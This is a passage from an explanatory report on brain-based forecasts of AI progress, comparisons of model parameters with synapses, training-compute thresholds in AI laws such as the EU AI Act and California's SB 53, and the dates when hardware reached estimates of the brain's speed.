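Forecasters could also start from the brain and reach a much more sceptical conclusion. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to pay a person. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

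| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become available | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| Caution about AI itself does not delay it | 90% |
| Wars do not prevent it | 70% |
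| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Estimates of the brain's speed matter most in the third row, which has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used them to judge how much compute it would take to run an AI worker, and doubted that chips would become cheap enough in time.

Because so many probabilities are multiplied together, a small bias in all of them changes the result a lot. If each of the ten probabilities were 80%, the product would be 11%, more than 25 times higher. People also find it hard to estimate each probability as if every earlier condition had already been met. If AI already learned faster than people and worked for less than $25 an hour, companies would have an enormous incentive to build chips and power plants, so 46% may be too low for that step. Cotra's definition was also easier to meet,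 because she required a large effect on economic growth and did not specify how many jobs AI must be able to do.

### The forecast six years later

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model in a report published in early 2023. He added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about the hardest question, because AI had improved mainly through more computing and developers could measure better methods by how much computing they saved. She and Davidson had also come close on spending and chip prices. Their large mistake, in his view, was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it had roughly tripled each year.

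Alexander took his figures from an analysis by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans for the next few years. The forecasters assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Computing itself accounted for a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms for a factor of 3.0. The expected total growth and the actual growth in computing alone are both 3.6 by coincidence.

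The difference matters because the gap was so large. GPT-3 had used roughly 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is close to 10³⁵, which is twelve powers of ten higher. The time needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 at the first rate and in 2032 at the second. The trends Cotra assumed after 2025 were slower than both, at 2.3 to 2.6 times a year, and would take about 30 years to close the gap, until 2050.

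She assumed slower progress than the image study had found, but this explains only part of the error. Even the study's rate, halving every 16 months, is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, far below 3.0. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on it, while the most advanced AI systems had more room to improve.

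The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had expected. When Alexander considered only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, the model's date hardly changed, because the high and low anchors had roughly cancelled out. This partly answers Roodman's objection, although Alexander admitted that it might have been luck. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.)

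Nostalgebraist was therefore right that a few inputs controlled the result, but the input that proved wrong was the one he had mentioned in passing. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but the new approach he expected had not appeared by early 2026. Alexander thought the methods of 2020 had simply succeeded sooner.

Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for human-level AI when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander was impressed that correcting so few inputs brought the forecast into line with current opinion. This agreement does not confirm the model, because current opinion is also a forecast, and nobody can yet check whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or anything near it, is the right requirement.

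Economists have continued to build on this approach. In GATE, a model of AI's economic effects that Epoch AI released in 2025, the share of work that AI can do depends on effective compute. The model reuses estimates of the brain's speed to estimate how much computing an AI worker needs.

### Grants, research and careers

Cotra's forecast influenced people who worked on AI safety. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a March 2023 survey by Sam Clarke and a colleague that asked people what they based their views on when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra's report came second, behind respondents' own reasoning. Hobbhahn called it the "canonical model", and Epoch AI had heard by 2022 that people were using the report's results in their work on AI governance.

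The report's effect on someone's plans would have depended on what they already believed. A 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 gave a student who had assumed that human-level AI was centuries away good reason to consider a career in AI safety soon. Someone who already expected transformative AI within ten years had reason to study longer or choose slower research, because the report's median was 2050. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, used the report to persuade one another to work on AI safety.

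Yudkowsky thought the harm was much greater. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held badly mistaken views about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views were "in control of funding". He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter said that many of Open Philanthropy's staff expected transformative AI in less than 30 years, and that many thought the foundation's money could do more good if such AI came early. The commenter also said that most of its spending on AI safety went to projects that would be useful in that case. Another recalled that the foundation had deliberately acted on the possibility of powerful AI within 20 years. This would be a sensible way to use a forecast as uncertain as Cotra's, because a grant for safety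 research may be worthless if it comes too late. But these accounts may be biased, since people friendly to the foundation would be likely to remember its decisions this way.

Yudkowsky replied that a funder who thinks a danger is distant and unlikely tends to get research that treats it that way. He also said that when Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, all the money went to essays arguing that advanced AI would arrive later or pose less risk. If so, the judges may have been too ready to accept late dates, but the prizes are not evidence that the foundation postponed any grants.

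Some of the decisions people argue about came before Cotra's forecast, so it could not have caused them. Open Philanthropy, for example, made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, three years before she finished the report.

The median published in Cotra's report may have misled outsiders, such as a researcher choosing a career in 2021, more than the foundation's own staff. One participant in the discussion remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. The speakers feared that saying it openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger.

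The foundation soon had newer estimates than 2050. Davidson had a working version of his model by December 2021, according to someone who helped to build it, and Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. If the 2050 estimate delayed any of the foundation's grants, it probably did so for about two years.

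## Comparing model parameters with synapses

Cotra assumed in her forecast that a network as powerful as a brain would have about 300 trillion parameters, a figure she worked out from the computing speed such a network would need. As language models grew, a much simpler comparison became popular, in which one parameter is equivalent to one synapse and a model with 100 trillion parameters is therefore "brain-sized". The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and people who make this comparison usually choose the lowest figure.

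### What a parameter and a synapse share

The comparison has some basis, because artificial neural networks began as simplified models of the brain. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a parameter and adds up the results. The parameter sets how strongly one neuron affects another, as the strength of a synapse does in the brain. Brains and artificial networks both learn by changing these strengths.

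One parameter can do the work of many synapses. A language model applies the same parameters to every word of a text, and a chip can use each of them thousands of times a second. A synapse connects two particular neurons and typically carries one signal a second or less. To perform the same operation in two places, the brain needs two sets of synapses.

In other ways a synapse does more than a parameter. Its effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over several milliseconds, and its strength keeps changing throughout life, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Each learning synapse in the K computer simulation used 24 bytes of memory, while a language model's parameter usually takes one or two. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, or even whether the number is above or below one.

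### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021 Cerebras, a start-up that makes the world's largest computer chip, announced that its machines could handle models with 120 trillion parameters. VentureBeat (2021) quoted Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, on "brain-scale neural networks", and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the number with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The largest models at the time had about a trillion parameters. Feldman told Wired that Cerebras had tested its hardware with "synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model of that size, because nobody had one.

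The rumour came from the same Wired article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman said, adding that it would not be ready for several years. That would have made it nearly 600 times as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Feldman was repeating what he had heard about another company's plans, and he had a reason to expect enormous models, since an analyst in the article thought the new hardware made sense only for training the largest ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and an investor in Cerebras, was more cautious. Asked whether a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would necessarily be smarter, he said it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic".

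By the end of 2022 people were sharing a graphic that showed a small GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4. One viral tweet gave the two parameter counts and predicted "something absolutely mindblowing". The claim was now circulating without Feldman's name or any indication that it was second-hand.

Futurism reported that Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview and said he didn't know where such rumours came from. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the graphic. Altman's denial settles the question of GPT-4's size, but Feldman may still have heard correctly, because OpenAI could have discussed a model that large in 2021 and then changed its plans.

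OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing how many parameters it had. In April, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune, Altman said that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways.

### What BaGuaLu trained

Meanwhile, Chinese researchers had announced a model with even more parameters than the rumoured GPT-4. BaGuaLu is a system for training very large networks on China's newest Sunway supercomputer. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with 'brain-scale' AI model* (2022) reported that the supercomputer had run a model with 174 trillion parameters that was "as sophisticated as a human brain".

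The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had encouraged the comparison but had not gone that far. In *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues wrote that the number of parameters "rivals the number of synapses in a human brain". The paper was about the engineering problems of dividing work among processors, choosing where to store the data and how precisely to store each number, and keeping all the processors equally busy. Their conference paper on BaGuaLu reported training models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and said only that the system was capable of training one with 174 trillion.

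The team had therefore shown that a supercomputer could hold a network of that size and run training steps on it, but they had not produced a finished model that people could use. The parameter count would have been 174 trillion even if training had stopped after the first step. The survey *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) nevertheless listed BaGuaLu in a table of models "released in recent years", alongside fully trained models in wide use.

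Four years later, some of the same researchers built a successor, described in *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 graphics chips at more than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The earlier "brain-scale" model had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### Geoffrey Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, looked at the same numbers and was struck by how much models knew with far fewer connections than a brain. People who spread the GPT-4 rumour, by contrast, assumed that a model would need as many connections as a brain to be as intelligent.

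Geoffrey Hinton had believed for fifty years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. TIME reported that he changed his mind in February 2023, when he came to think that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big". He left Google that May and began explaining why in public. According to Fortune (2023), he said that the brain has 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion. He also said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". Taken literally, his numbers mean that each of the model's connections held tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as one of the brain's.

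That month Hinton also told the audience at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, why he had changed his mind. He said he was "sounding the alarm", MIT Sloan reported. He probably reached his largest audience on the television programme 60 Minutes. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he told viewers that a chatbot with a trillion connections "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion". The interviewer, Scott Pelley, did not dispute the comparison and moved on to how well anyone understands these systems.

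Hinton had made the argument to other researchers the day before that broadcast, at a panel organised by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT. He said that digital systems can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" (CBMM transcript, 2023). He thought they were probably a better form of intelligence, but one that could not have evolved because it uses so much energy. None of the next three speakers challenged the count. Pietro Perona of the California Institute of Technology said that some of what people know comes from having a body. Demis Hassabis agreed with much of what Hinton had said, but compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, saying that AI developers had been lucky to find a huge store of human knowledge ready to use.

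Hassabis's remark suggests that GPT-4 also knew so much because it was trained on so much text. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, the Stanford researcher Surya Ganguli estimates that a person learns language from about 100 million words, while a modern AI system learns from about 10 trillion. The system gets 100,000 times as much text but, by Hinton's estimate, ends up with only hundreds of times as much knowledge. It therefore learns less from each word, although it stores more in each connection.

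In response to the point about data, Hinton told the panel that people used to compare a student, who already knows a great deal, with a network that knows nothing. He said that if a trained language model and a student both try an unfamiliar task, the gap in how many examples they need is much smaller.

The brain may also have little need to limit how many connections it uses. In an interview published by AIhub, Hinton estimated that people move their eyes to look at something new about 10 billion times in their lives. With 100 trillion synapses, that leaves 10,000 for each look. By contrast, a language model with a trillion parameters that trains on 10 trillion words has to fit ten words into each parameter. The other speaker had heard statisticians say that networks with far more connections than examples could not work. Hinton had tried the brain's ratio of connections to examples on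 a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which would take about 600 million parameters. He maintains that such networks do work, mainly because training stops early. The brain may therefore store little in each synapse because it has so many, not because its way of learning is worse.

A chatbot's trillion connections also have a narrower use than the brain's synapses. The brain uses many of its synapses to see, move and control the body, but Hinton counts all of them in his comparison as if they stored general knowledge.

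Hinton's claim about learning algorithms is hard to judge directly because nobody knows what the brain's algorithm is. In a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton himself said that researchers know how to adjust the connections in a digital network, but not how a brain gets the information it needs to adjust its own. He has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on counting parameters or synapses. Developers can run many identical copies of a digital model, and, as Perona also pointed out, one machine can pass what it has learned to another by sending its parameters, which is much faster than people can teach each other.

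Hinton has since taken his warnings to politicians, but the numbers seem to have mattered less there. In *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton's Conversation on AI*, a student's account that mentions no figures, Higgins (2025) writes that Hinton compared AI with the brain while speaking publicly with the US senator at Georgetown University in November 2025. He left the number of connections out of his testimony to a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026). He argued instead that language models understand sentences in basically the same way as people, and said most experts expected AI to become more intelligent than people within 20 years. The senators asked mainly about jobs, regulation and the testing of chatbots.

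### Why parameter counts became a poor guide

For a few years the number of parameters was a reasonable guide to what a language model could do. OpenAI's first GPT, released in 2018, had about 110 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had about 1,600 times as many and was far more capable. Developers then found several ways to improve models without making them larger.

One way to improve language models without adding parameters was to train them on more text. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training the two took about the same amount of computation, so DeepMind had been using too much of it on making models larger.

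Developers also began to build models that use only a few of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects 8 of 256. The developers of several such models have published their sizes, which Zhai and colleagues collected:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share used |
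|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DBRX | 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3% |

Kimi K2 has nearly eight times as many parameters as DBRX but uses slightly fewer for each token. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, Kimi K2's total parameter count is about 1% of that number, and the count it uses for each token is about 0.03%. It isn't obvious which percentage is the better comparison, because most of the brain's synapses are also silent at any given moment.

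BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter model was also a mixture-of-experts model, which is one reason the count could be so high. Google's Switch Transformer, another model of this kind, had reached 1.6 trillion in January 2021. Kimi K2 came out more than four years later, has a third fewer parameters and can do far more. In 2023 TIME wrote that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years if growth continued at the same rate. Kimi K2 would have to grow almost a hundredfold to reach that number.

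Since 2024 developers have also improved results by having models do more computation before they answer. With the same parameters, a model can write out a long series of intermediate steps, check them and try another approach. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter in use, or about 65 billion FLOP for Kimi K2, so a 100-token answer takes about 6.5 trillion. If a model of that size first writes 10,000 tokens of working, the computation rises about a hundredfold, but the parameter count stays at 1.04 trillion.

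## Training-compute thresholds in law

Since 2023, lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful AI models have used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI developer. They have mostly ignored parameter counts. The main thresholds are 10 to 100 times one estimate of the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32. This appears to be a coincidence, because the published explanations of the thresholds refer to existing AI models and never to the brain.

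### The thresholds and their legal status

| Law | Threshold | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | 100 | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | 100 | In force since January 2026 |
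| New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | 100 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Joe Biden's executive order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and show how they had tested them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office.

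Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. An amendment that came into force a week earlier delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but did not change the duties already in force. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

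The Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dated from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so.

California's law requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

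New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state began registering developers in November 2026 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

Congress could still override these state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill that would suspend them for three years. As of 4 November, Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems, according to 張's Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

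### How lawmakers chose the numbers

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU threshold was meant "to capture the most advanced models", which only a handful of companies were developing. Citing Epoch AI, it adds that training a model that met the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant for the next generation of models. KSL's 2024 news report *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* said that no publicly available model had reached the threshold in SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law. That bill required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of at least $100 million. People who had written such rules admitted that the numbers were an imperfect way to separate existing models from more powerful future ones.

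Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but later legislation kept the 10²⁶ figure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the later bill's scope drew on SB 1047, the EU Act and a report by experts Newsom had appointed. New York then adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

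None of these documents justifies its threshold with an estimate of the brain's computation. The New York bill contains no such estimate. The California committee's analysis mentions the "technological singularity", but only as something that might follow if AI could create its own successor.

Some of the people who advised on these laws may still have been thinking about the brain. People working on AI governance were already using Cotra's forecast, which may have helped make training compute seem the natural thing to regulate. But the forecast is an unlikely source for the thresholds themselves, because even its lowest anchor has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the highest threshold.

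### Why the lifetime comparison has no legal meaning

Carlsmith's synapse-counting range implies a lifetime figure of anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU threshold could therefore equal anywhere from a tenth of a lifetime to a thousand lifetimes, and the US threshold anywhere from one lifetime to ten thousand. The range is so wide that almost any threshold lawmakers might have considered in 2023 would have been close to some estimate of a human lifetime.

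The thresholds are near the lifetime figure because of what AI companies could afford in 2023. If lawmakers had based them on the largest models of 2019, they might have chosen 10²³ FLOP, which is about what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar and a tenth of the lifetime figure. If they had based them on the largest training runs of 2026, at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they might have chosen a threshold hundreds of times the lifetime figure.

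A developer's legal duties don't depend on whether its model resembles a person. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has used nine times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, on the usual estimate, but it still falls below the EU threshold. The US order's threshold for biological models was a tenth of a lifetime's computation, presumably because a model that designs proteins or viruses could be dangerous without being generally intelligent.

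Proposals for international treaties vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which specify thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the lifetime figure. Another would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two at 10²⁷.

People can also get the comparison wrong by confusing total computation with speed. The California committee's analysis describes SB 1047's threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second", but the bill's threshold was a total number of operations. A computer that ran at that speed would be about 250 million times as fast as the supercomputer Fugaku.

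### The case for counting training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins. For most language models, the total is roughly

6 FLOP × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

The factor is six because processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites the Commission guidelines' example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the guidelines' figure.

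Compute thresholds let regulators act before a model is finished. The California and New York laws apply to a developer that has started training and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, even if it hasn't yet done so. A model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument for thresholds, describing compute as a measurable input that allows early intervention, though only an indirect indicator of risk.

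Most supporters want to use a threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, not to determine which ones are dangerous. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues) calls compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with tests of a model's capabilities. The EU Act partly works this way. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its performance on tests or its number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

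A high threshold also spares most companies any work. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded the US threshold of 10²⁶. But this advantage is shrinking. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU threshold and 81 above the US one. One company may own several of these models, so the number of companies will probably grow more slowly.

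California's revenue test limits the heaviest duties to a small number of companies, but Newsom's experts had advised against tests of this type. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), they warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics could miss important developers, and thought training compute might be the "most attractive option". A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an extremely powerful model and face only the lighter duties.

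### The case against

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), so models that are no longer exceptional keep exceeding the threshold. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress may allow a model as dangerous as the ones lawmakers had in mind to fall below it.

At the threefold yearly gain that Alexander cited, an ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would have required about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the EU threshold. This is a rough guide, because the rate differs between tasks.

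DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less computation. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it, but it would also leave more of these efficient frontier models below it.

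Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but requires much less of developers.

Developers can also make a small model more capable by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's output. According to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the original version of New York's act covered some distilled models even if training them took less computation. The replacement text dropped that clause.

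Computation that a model uses after training is a newer problem. The California and New York laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including any that a developer does later, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its training into stages. But neither law counts the computation used to run the finished model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a critique of the measure, notes that running a model takes FLOP too. A model may solve much harder problems if it writes out more working before each answer, but this doesn't change its legal status.

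Regulators also cannot easily check how much compute a developer has used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators rely on what developers report, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to verify the totals or detect an undisclosed training run. This weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure, since it is easy mainly for developers, who have the records.

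### Objections that also apply to forecasts based on the brain

Algorithmic progress is as much of a problem for forecasters as for lawmakers, because both use an amount of computation to judge what a machine can do, and better methods change what it can do with that amount. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better data and new model designs can raise a model's abilities without extra computation. Cotra allowed for too little algorithmic progress, and the legal thresholds don't automatically adjust for it.

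The objection about computation after training also applies to Cotra's anchors, because they too tie an ability to a total amount of training computation. Moravec and Kurzweil left out training and concentrated on the computation needed to run a mind. Developers can now improve results by using more computation to train a system or to run it, so neither amount is enough by itself to predict what the system can do.

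Developers' reports are hard to check, but this is a problem only for the laws. Forecasters have a worse measurement problem, because nobody can work out how many operations a brain performs, whereas an auditor with full access to a company's records could do so for its chips.

A compute threshold can be useful even if it measures ability poorly. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, and safety tests can show that the model is harmless. By contrast, someone who chooses a career or an investment because of a forecast may wait decades to find out whether it was right.

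## When hardware reached the estimates and what AI could do then

The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, Carlsmith's in 2008 and Kurzweil's in 2011. Human-level AI did not arrive in any of those years. Language models with broad knowledge came more than a decade later, AI began to settle famous problems in mathematics in 2026, and robots still can't do most of the physical work that people do.

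### The dates

Any date for hardware parity depends on how one counts operations and prices. For supercomputers, the table below uses TOP500, a list of the world's fastest machines published every June and November, which ranks them by the speed they sustain while solving a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. For the $1,000 device, the table uses the launch price of one graphics card, excluding the rest of the computer, and the maker's figure for its peak speed on 32-bit numbers. The table counts one FLOP as one of Moravec's instructions or one of Kurzweil's calculations.

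| Operations a second | Who estimated it | Fastest supercomputer | Device for about $1,000 | What the best AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec in 1988 | 2002 | 2017 | 2002: draw a chess match with the world champion. 2017: beat the world's best Go player |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec in 1998 | 2005 | Not yet | 2005: drive a car along a 132-mile desert course |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | 2008 | Not yet | 2008: beat a Go professional, given a nine-stone head start |
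| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2011 | Not yet | 2011: win the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, for simulating spiking neurons | 2022 | Not yet | 2022: hold a conversation, write essays and short programs |

The forecasts for supercomputers were good. In 1998 Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second within about a decade, and one did in seven years. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ in the early 2010s, and they did.

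Cheap hardware was slower. The GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card from 2017, ran at 1.13 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored*. The new RTX 5080 was priced at $999 in January 2025, according to The FPS Review. NVIDIA's specifications list its speed as 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 180 times slower than the $1,000 computer Kurzweil had expected by then.

### How the counting rules move the dates

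A chip can process more numbers at once if each number has fewer bits. Hardware costing $1,000 reached 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2018 if we count 8-bit operations, but has not yet done so if we count 32-bit ones. Nvidia released the RTX 2080 Ti graphics card that September, at a starting price of $999 according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Turing GeForce RTX Technology & Architecture*. Tübingen ML Cloud's *Rtx 2080 ti* lists the card's speed as 1.34 × 10¹³ operations a second with 32-bit numbers and 2.15 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit whole numbers.

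Adjusted for US consumer price inflation, $1,000 in 1998, when Moravec made his forecast, was worth about $1,950 in January 2025. The larger RTX 5090 launched that month at $1,999.

| Rule | Card | Speed | When about $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, prices of the day | RTX 5080 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | Not yet |
| 32-bit, 1998 dollars | RTX 5090 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | January 2025 |
| 8-bit, prices of the day | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.15 × 10¹⁴ | September 2018 |

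Moravec's 1998 forecast of a $1,000 machine in the 2020s came true if one adjusts for inflation and counts only the price of the card, not of a whole computer. His later forecast of 2028 to 2038 was too cautious.

Eight-bit arithmetic may be precise enough for comparing computers with the brain. In 2015, researchers who measured synapses in a rat's brain estimated that they come in about 26 distinguishable strengths, so recording a synapse's strength takes fewer than five bits. Trained neural networks also usually run well on 8-bit numbers. But Moravec and Kurzweil based their trends on computers that used more precise arithmetic, so a forecaster who switches to lower precision partway along the trend will mistake the switch for progress in hardware.

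Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that mixing precisions in this way nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Nvidia's highest figure for the RTX 5090, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, is for 4-bit calculations in which half of the multiplications can be skipped because they involve zeros. That is 32 times the card's 32-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 32-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.67 years, so the gap between the two figures equals more than eight years of progress.

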